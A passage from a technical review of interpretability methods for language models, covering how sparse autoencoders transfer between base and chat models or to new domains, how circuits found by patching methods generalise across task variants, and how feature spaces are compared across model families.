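Training a large SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train one on a base model with web text and reuse it on the chat version. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to study conversations with later, chat-trained versions of GPT-4o. The SAE was trained on the base version with 136 billion tokens of pretraining text.

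Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured how much worse SAEs perform after such a transfer in three model families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of two Gemma 2, two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general pretraining dataset, for each SAE. They then changed the evaluation text and the model one at a time. Switching to chat text while staying in the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models with chat text, even though the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much text.

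The text again made more difference than the version of the model, but the test differed from the one on Qwen 1.5. Galichin and colleagues used the same SAE throughout and changed the text it reconstructed, so they measured a general loss of quality rather than whether a particular concept was missing.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. That could easily explain why the base and chat versions are similar internally, but it is less clear why it would help an SAE trained only on web text. Whatever the cause, a comparison that transfers base SAEs to all three families will probably make Qwen look better, even if the particular feature being studied doesn't differ between them.

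Even when reconstruction is good, the latents may be active on different tokens in the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13–17% of the total. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the model and layer. Since each SAE activates 100 latents per token, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. A label based on a latent's activity in the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model.

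They call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. Their method favours that conclusion, because an SAE trained only on a base model has to describe the chat model with the base model's latents. A new feature could show up only as reconstruction error. When they tried to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, the best combination of 64 latents reached a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with it. This agrees with the weak performance of the Pile SAE on Qwen 1.5, though they didn't run the same test with an SAE trained on chat.

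Transfer can also fail more badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that the outcome depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. For Gemma 2B, some latents seemed to carry over even though the SAE as a whole performed poorly on the fine-tuned model.

Training SAEs on the chat model itself doesn't solve the problem if the text is still web text. Google DeepMind trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat versions of Gemma 2 on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat, so they retrained some on real chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both approaches improved how well the latents detected harmful intent in users' requests by similar amounts.

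But the fine-tuned SAEs closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations from the model. The probe was almost perfect, so the information was present in the model. Smith and colleagues also tried adding the detection task's prompts to the fine-tuning text and resetting some latents to free them for new concepts, but neither made a clear difference.

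Both changes should have helped if rarity were the only obstacle. Smith and colleagues suggest that their measurements may have been too noisy to show an effect. It is also possible that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or that SAEs learn the relevant concepts imperfectly even from suitable text. A concept that is rare in web text is likely to be missing from an SAE dictionary trained on that text, but making the concept common in the training text may not be enough to give it a clean latent.

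### Medical SAEs for Gemma 2

Medical text is much narrower than web text or chat. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should train SAEs for particular domains instead of building ever larger general ones. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers (roughly 50 million tokens). About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions.

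Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, at every sparsity level they tested. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction also degraded the model's predictions less.

O'Neill and colleagues then tried to predict each SAE's remaining error from the original activation with a linear map. This worked better for Gemma Scope's general SAEs, which suggests that they lacked some directions that a dictionary could have included. That fits the idea that they had used their latents to represent other things.

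All of this scoring used medical text, which gave the medical SAEs an advantage because they were trained on similar text. The Qwen SAEs had a similar advantage on their own text. This advantage is useful for studying how Gemma answers medical questions, but it doesn't show that the SAEs learned medicine in general rather than the style and topics of exam questions. Testing them on hospital notes or research articles would help distinguish between the two.

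The small amount of text is also a concern. Ghosh and colleagues found that 50 million tokens was too little to make most latents reproducible in Gemma 2 2B, so a second medical SAE might explain just as much variance with a substantially different set of latents.

To see what the dictionaries contained, O'Neill and colleagues had a language model label the latents and gave each label an F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the predicted passages really do activate the latent, and how many of the activating passages the label catches. A perfect score is 1. These are the examples they give for each SAE, ordered by score:

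| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Used" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | "Often" | 0.98 |
| "Lapse", as in "prolapse" | 0.97 | Mean, average and age | 0.97 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Specificity of diagnostic tests | 0.94 | Blocking and obstruction | 0.94 |
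| Atria and ventricles of the heart | 0.93 | Medical images | 0.91 |
| Words for exceptions and inclusions | 0.92 | "Overall" | 0.91 |
| Catalase test for bacteria | 0.91 | "Nothing", "anything", "something" | 0.91 |
| Hair cells in the ear | 0.91 | | |

The labels support O'Neill and colleagues' claim, since most of those on the left are clinical concepts and most of those on the right are common words. The scores don't distinguish the two dictionaries, because both columns average 0.95. A latent can score highly without having anything to do with medicine. The latent for "often" scores 0.98 because it tracks a single word, like the "papers" latent in an untrained model.

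Even the labels overstate the contrast somewhat, since the medical SAE has latents for negation and for a word fragment, while Gemma Scope has some for medical images and obstructions. Both lists are selections, so they don't show what proportion of either SAE's latents are clinical. The medical SAE in the overall score comparison also seems to have been larger, with about 65,000 latents to Gemma Scope's 32,000, which would give it room for rarer concepts regardless of its training text.

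A better test of relevance would compare how often each latent is active in medical and general text. A latent for the word "often" should be active at about the same rate in both, while a latent for mononucleosis should be active much more often in medical text. Researchers could also ablate a latent and check whether the model's medical answers change more than its other answers.

Smith and colleagues point out a separate problem with interpretability scores. Researchers usually average them over all latents, which gives a latent that is rarely active as much weight as one that is always active. Suppose an SAE has 990 latents for specific pairs of words, each active on one token in 10,000 and scoring 0.95. It also has ten uninterpretable latents, each active on half of all tokens and scoring 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.94, but weighting each latent by its frequency lowers the average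 to 0.12. Most latents active on a typical token are uninterpretable, despite the high ordinary average.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the weighted average too. This is a sensible correction, but the weighted average doesn't measure relevance. A latent for "a" and "an" is frequent and easy to label, so it would raise the weighted average of a medical dictionary without adding medical content. The weights also depend on the text, so the weighted scores of two SAEs are comparable only if they are computed on the same evaluation text.

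### Adding a small SAE for a new domain

A researcher with a good general SAE may not want to replace it for every new domain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the original SAE and add a small one that learns only what the original misses. They call the method SAE Boost. The original SAE stays frozen and produces a reconstruction x̂ of an activation x. The new SAE also takes x as its input, but it learns to predict the error:

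e = x − x̂

If its prediction is ê, the combined reconstruction is x̂ + ê.

Suppose a general SAE has no latent for the direction (0, 1) and reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0). The error is (0, 4). The added SAE can learn a latent with the direction (0, 1) and set it to 4, which makes the combined reconstruction exact. It doesn't need another latent for (1, 0), because the general SAE already covers that part. Its decoder has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active.

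Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an SAE they had trained on educational web pages, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE from the Llama Scope collection. Each added SAE had 1,024 latents and learned from a billion tokens of chemistry texts, Russian web pages or United Nations debates. The combined SAEs used about five more active latents per token and explained more of the variance in all three domains:

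| Evaluation text | Qwen: original | Qwen: with added SAE | Llama: original | Llama: with added SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

On general text, explained variance changed by less than 1% in every case. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE worked better on the new domain, reaching 85.0% on UN debates, but its score on general text fell from 71.9% to 51.5%. That may be acceptable for someone who is studying only UN debates, but not for someone who wants to use one dictionary on several kinds of text.

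Koriagin and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, adding 1,024 new latents to the original SAE and training only those. On UN debates this matched the boosted SAE's 77.4%, with 64 active latents per token instead of 61. On chemistry and Russian it did slightly better than boosting, again with more active latents. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding new latents while leaving the old ones unchanged, and training the new latents on the original SAE's error slightly reduces the number of active latents.

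Boosting needs a lot of training text. An added SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became minimal only after about 200 million tokens. O'Neill and colleagues' medical collection has about 50 million tokens, so it might well be too small for this method.

Some evidence suggests that the added latents represent new concepts. Koriagin and colleagues compared five chemistry latents with the nearest latents in the original dictionary. The nearest latents to the one for "oxygen in chemical contexts" concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. But a latent for energy values in chemistry had a near neighbour for chemical reactions, so not everything was new. The chemistry latents also scored higher on interpretability than the original ones, with 0.75 against 0.67 on one test. However, the researchers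 scored the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the original ones on web pages, so the difference may come partly from the text.

On Russian text, most of the original gap between Llama and Qwen came from their SAEs, and Qwen's had been trained mainly on English. Initially, Llama's SAE explained 20 percentage points more of the variance than Qwen's. After each was boosted with an added SAE trained on Russian, Qwen was about one point ahead. Someone who saw only the first result could have mistaken it for evidence that Qwen represents Russian in a more complicated way that is harder to break down into features.

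## One task, several datasets: when a feature or circuit fails on new prompts

After choosing a model and a dictionary, researchers still need prompts that represent the concept or task they are looking for. A latent that separates two kinds of prompt in one dataset may not separate them in another. The same problem affects circuits, which are sets of model components and connections said to carry out a given task.

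### Answerability in Gemma 2

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that represent answerability, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used a chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 20 and 31, with about 131,000 latents.

They searched with 2,000 prompts from SQuAD, a dataset of passages followed by questions. Half of the questions were answerable. They recorded each latent's value at the last token, picked the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and fitted a scale and an offset for each. They also trained a linear probe on the residual stream with the same prompts. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. This gap is unsurprising because the probe can use the whole residual stream.

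They then applied the same latents and probe to four other datasets:

| Dataset | Example of an unanswerable question | SQuAD latents at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage mentions an arrest but not the place, and the question is where it happened | A few do well |
| Equations | n = 17, u = 38, n * t = | Several do well |
| Celebrities | The age of "Tania Scott", a made-up name | A few do well |
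| BoolQ | A yes/no question paired with the wrong passage | Poor |

The probe was also uneven, doing well on the equations but badly on the celebrities, where a few latents beat it. According to the workshop abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the latents' performance on new datasets ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

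Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference to either the latents or the probe. Problems arose when the reason a question was unanswerable changed. In SQuAD the passage lacks the answer, whereas with a made-up celebrity the model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar. A model may not use the same feature for both.

Heindrich and colleagues did find Gemma latents with more than 80% accuracy for every dataset when they searched each one separately. Luck can't explain this, because if all 131,000 latents guessed at random on the 600 celebrity prompts, the best would score only about 59%. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those the SQuAD search had found. Combining several SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but the combination transferred no better than the best single latent.

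So someone who searched only with SQuAD could label a latent "answerability" when it covers only one kind of answerability, or conclude that Gemma has no feature for recognizing unknown celebrities. The researchers also tried unofficial SAEs for a Llama 3 chat model and found no latent that was accurate enough. This is weak evidence about Llama, because the SAEs may be the problem.

### How researchers find a circuit and compare two of them

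Circuit discovery usually starts with pairs of prompts. In the indirect object task, a clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with another name. A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one connection (an edge) the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. The change in the output shows how much that edge matters.

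Llama 3.1 8B has roughly a million edges, so testing each one separately would take too long. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once. Researchers average the estimates over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

They judge the result by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit still responds to the clean prompt:

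f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if m is higher with only the circuit intact than for the full model.

To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one:

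J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose circuit A has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B has edges 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of their six distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.33, although each circuit contains half of the other. The similarity expected by chance increases with circuit size. It is about 0.026 for two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's edges, and about 0.005 for sets of 1%.

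### Variants of the same task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists the object in each box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what is in one of them.

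They built 32 variants of these tasks by changing one aspect at a time:

- Complexity: three people instead of two, or more boxes to keep track of.
- Syntax: a different order of names, a passive sentence, or a question about a box in a different position in the list.
- Domain: "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John, or coloured boxes instead of lettered ones.

For each variant they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from the other variant in a pair, and counted a failure if it did worse there than that variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. They set the threshold by resampling the test prompts. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants, leaving out tasks that a model could not do well enough:

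| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The failures can be large. When Qwen had to name the contents of the eighth box in a list, the circuit found on those prompts had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box prompts scored 0.27. On first-box prompts, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 and the first-box circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues count the 1.22 as a successful transfer because they look only for shortfalls, but a circuit that overshoots by 22% doesn't match the model exactly either.

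Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions involved indirect objects. Replacing the names with letters caused this failure in all three models. The other three involved the last box in an entity-binding list.

The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred. Median similarity was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had a similarity of only 0.36, yet on each kind of problem, the two worked equally well.

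A circuit can have high faithfulness and still contain more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, the resulting circuit in Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found on each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who treated the mixed prompts as one task could easily have published this circuit as the mechanism for that task.

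### Whether circuits for different tasks do different work

A circuit can also be too general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They did the same with individual MLP neurons.

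Circuits made of components were consistent across prompts. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons.

To find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, Li and Subramani ablated it and measured the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they ablated the other five circuits. A specificity gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do. They repeated this with circuits found by relevance patching (RelP), another gradient-based method. These are the gaps in percentage points:

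| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |

In every model, neuron circuits were much more specific than component circuits. The differences between models are harder to trust because they depend on the method. Gemma's component circuits look fairly specific under RelP but not under EAP-IG. Under EAP-IG, the gap for neurons is 24 points larger in Qwen than in Llama 3.2 3B, but only 12 points larger if ablation replaces each neuron's activation with an average value instead of zero.

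Some of the overlap in Gemma follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 24 components, and almost all of those selected by EAP-IG are MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which gives a similarity of at least 0.85 however different the tasks are. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components, so its circuits can differ much more.

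Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and got much the same result as for neurons. For the indirect object task, ablating the 256 latents shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top latents made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, averaging over prompts hides the latents researchers most want to find.

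Consistency can also change during a model's training. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits through the pretraining of Ai2's OLMo-2-1B and found that reuse across prompts was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then fell. They didn't include OLMo in the specificity comparison, so we can't use their OLMo results to judge whether specificity differs between model families.

### When overlap predicts success: arithmetic in digits and words

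Overlap may still be informative when a model handles one version of a task much better than another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from six families on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

For each format, they found the 1% of MLP units that mattered most. They recorded the model's own answers to a problem and its sign-flipped version, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and looked for the units that pushed the model towards the first answer over the second. The usual method looks for units that push the model towards the correct answer, which makes little sense if the model rarely gives that answer.

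| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were also better at the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian result was not statistically significant. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 13 models, several from the same families. A factor such as a model's general ability could also raise both overlap and accuracy.

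Results for single problems are less open to that objection because they compare problems within one model. de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each worded problem engaged the digit circuit. The model almost always answered wrong when engagement was low, and high engagement made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it. They also patched the circuit's activations, and the circuit's causal effect again predicted which problems the model solved.

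For Llama 3.1 8B, circuit engagement explained 11.0% of the variation in which English problems the model got right, about as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.9%). For Spanish problems, uncertainty explained far more (20.4%) than engagement did (5.3%). Circuit engagement is therefore more useful for explaining failures than as the best predictor of them.

Rai and colleagues found that Llama's digit and word circuits for addition worked well on each other's prompts. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic study, because Rai and colleagues used easier problems that Llama got right at least 97% of the time in both formats. The overlap figures in the two studies aren't comparable, since one is for the top 5% of edges and the other is for the top 1% of MLP units.

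### Several mechanisms, or an unstable method

When a circuit fails on new prompts, the model may be using a different mechanism for them, or the discovery method may be so unstable that it would return a different circuit even if rerun on the original prompts.

Several studies have found that circuits are unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled prompts, paraphrased them and changed the circuit-finding method's settings in GPT-2 Small and two Llama 3.2 1B models. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one search method, ACDC, finds different circuits if it checks the attention heads within each layer in a different order. Li and Subramani found that the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23,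 lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that GPT-2 Small's circuits vary with researchers' choices but are more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

Some of the variation may come from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual indirect-object prompts, rather than approximating it with gradients, and the effects still varied greatly from prompt to prompt. They treat this as statistical variance that researchers should report. Since approximation error can't explain the variation, one could just as well treat it as evidence that the model uses several mechanisms.

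*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the two explanations better by improving the method and checking which differences remain. To estimate an edge's effect, EAP-IG moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in steps, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 and then to 10, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change and gets 3 × 10 = 30. CEAP gets 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14, which is how much the output gains through that activation.

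When new prompts came from the same template, the circuits found by CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more. Circuits still differed between templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. This is good evidence that the model processes some templates differently.

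The failed transfers in the experiments by Rai and colleagues are weaker evidence for several mechanisms than their number suggests. The noise threshold accounts for variation from using a different sample of test prompts, but not from finding the circuit again on different discovery prompts. This matters because circuits vary in quality. In GPT-2, the circuit found on indirect-object prompts with one order of names scored 0.85 on a mixture of both orders, while the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.73.

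The paper reports that circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. This suggests a real difference, but 0.58 can't be the right baseline for every task, because in Qwen, circuits for neighbouring box positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76 even though they came from different variants.

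A fairer test would find two circuits for each variant, using separate samples of prompts, and swap them within and between variants. If swapping within a variant lowers faithfulness by 0.10 and swapping between variants lowers it by 0.12, the difference between variants accounts for little of the loss. If the losses are 0.02 and 0.30, the model probably uses different mechanisms for the variants. A real gap between variants should also persist with more prompts and other discovery methods, while a gap caused by noise should shrink.

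Ablation can provide further evidence about whether two variants rely on separate mechanisms. If they do, removing the edges found only in the first variant's circuit should reduce performance more on the first variant than on the second, and removing those found only in the second's circuit should do the opposite. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds that circuits with little overlap can each be faithful to the same task, so removing one might do no harm because a redundant circuit can still perform the task.

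Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly put the two variants in different groups. Circuits found on these groups clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two with random groups. For the other pairs, grouping by edges did not consistently beat random grouping. Different mechanisms are therefore a plausible explanation for a few changes, such as replacing names with letters, but the 86 one-way transfers could still be largely due to the circuit-finding method.

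## Matching feature spaces: Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Mamba

Directions in two models cannot be compared directly, so Lan and colleagues looked at when latents are active and how their directions lie relative to one another. They compared models within each of the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families.

### Pairing the latents and filtering the pairs

Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models and recorded every latent's activation on every token. They then calculated the correlation between each latent in one SAE and every latent in the other, and matched it to the one with the highest correlation. Two latents for "Tuesday" will activate on the same tokens, so they correlate strongly regardless of their directions.

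This procedure gives every latent a partner, even if the other dictionary contains nothing like it. Lan and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs in three ways:

- They removed pairs in which the latents were most active on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or end-of-text markers.
- They kept a pair only if the two latents had at least one token in common among the five that activated each most.
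- If several latents had the same partner, they removed those pairs.

In most comparisons, 10–30% of the pairs were left, typically about 20%.

The method requires both models to use the same tokenizer. If one model encodes a word as a single token and the other encodes it as three, there is no common list of tokens on which to correlate their latents. The main comparisons are therefore between closely related models, such as Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing latents by meaning, which worked for some examples but not consistently.

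The text samples were small, with 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would activate only about twice in such a sample, which is too few times for a reliable correlation. The results therefore mostly concern latents for common words and topics.

### Two ways to compare the arrangement

Lan and colleagues next compared the decoder directions of the surviving pairs. They put the directions in two matrices, X and Y, so that row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same pair, and then used two measures of similarity.

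Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts by splitting each matrix into its main directions of variation:

X = U S Vᵀ

It keeps the k largest for each model, which gives U_X and U_Y, and discards the rest as noise. It then looks for a weighted combination of the columns of U_X and one of the columns of U_Y that rise and fall together across the pairs as closely as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(U_X a, U_Y b), over all weights a and b

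It repeats this for further combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances. It measures how far apart every two latents are within one model:

D_ij(X) = ‖x_i − x_j‖

It does the same for the other model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is high if latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

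Rotating one of the spaces changes neither score. SVCCA also ignores stretching, while RSA does not. Suppose two toy models have these latents:

| Latent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tuesday | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Red | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue | (1, 2) | (5, 2) |

Dividing the first coordinate in model B by five gives model A's coordinates, so SVCCA is 1. But RSA is 0.5, because "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "red" in model A, but closer to "red" in model B.

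To get a baseline for each score, Lan and colleagues randomly shuffled the pairing of latents between the two models, usually 100 times, and recalculated the score each time. They counted the similarity as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores were as high as the real one.

### Results for Pythia, Gemma and Llama

For nearly all pairs of layers after the first, the similarity was significant. These are three of the comparisons:

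| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA with random pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | – | – |

The two Gemma 2 models score 0.70, far above chance. RSA is also well above its random baseline of 0.0004, but it is still low. Rotation preserves distances, so RSA would be close to 1 if one space were a rotated copy of the other. The results fit a looser version of the geometric hypothesis, in which a linear map that stretches some directions more than others can align part of one space with part of the other.

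Middle layers were the most similar. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M best matched layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. The first layers never matched significantly, perhaps because they contain few recognizable concepts. Later layers scored lower, which may partly explain the low score for Llama, since Lan and colleagues compared only layer 25 of 32. The two Llama SAEs also differed in size and type, so the score of 0.3 is weak evidence that Llama 3 and 3.1 are less alike than the two Gemma 2 models.

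All these scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters. The Gemma SAEs have 16,384 latents each, so if 20% of the pairs pass, the score covers about 3,300 latents and leaves out about 13,000. Some of the excluded latents may represent features that the other model lacks, and others may match poorly because of the seed or the small sample.

The filters also affect the score. For one pair of layers in the two Pythia models, removing the pairs with a shared partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. SVCCA compares the latents' directions, so latents that are active on the same words can still score low. In some comparisons, the chosen pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA close to zero.

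### Time, countries and emotions

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for related concepts, identified by keywords such as "rage" for emotions. They compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The "shuffled" columns give the average score after randomly re-pairing the latents within a group.

| Concept | Pythia: pairs | Pythia: SVCCA | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: pairs | Gemma: SVCCA | Gemma: shuffled |
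|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every group matched significantly except countries in Gemma, where the p-value was 0.07, meaning that about 7% of the shuffled pairings scored at least as high as the real one. That comparison had only 21 pairs, so the result doesn't show that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently. Shuffled scores are higher in small groups because SVCCA finds more accidental correlation there, so a small group needs a higher score to reach significance. For the same reason, the score of 0.83 for emotions in Pythia is not directly comparable with 0.59 for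 time.

### How the scores change with the SAE

The paper's appendices report the two controls from the second section. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70M with different seeds, SVCCA between matching layers averaged only 0.376. Two seeds gave 0.94 for a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The seed baseline therefore varies widely. The paper doesn't report one for Gemma or Llama, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.70 and 1 comes from the two Gemma models and how much from their SAEs.

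The low figure for Pythia-70M is probably due largely to how little its SAEs were trained. They were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs in the main comparison. In comparisons involving the less-trained SAEs, only about 2–4% of the pairs passed the filters.

The second control compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a copy whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. Both scores were very low, and about 1% of the pairs remained. This suggests that the similarity between trained models comes from what they have learned and not just from the text. The evidence would be stronger with better-trained SAEs, since comparisons using these SAEs kept few pairs anyway.

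Changing the SAE training text also had a large effect. On Pythia-70M, an SAE trained on the Pile and one trained on RedPajama, another general collection, were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but hardly similar at layers 2 and 4. These SAEs also differed in the amount of training text and the number of active latents, but two SAEs trained on 100 million tokens each, one on RedPajama and the other on OpenWebText, gave similarly mixed results.

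### A transformer against Mamba

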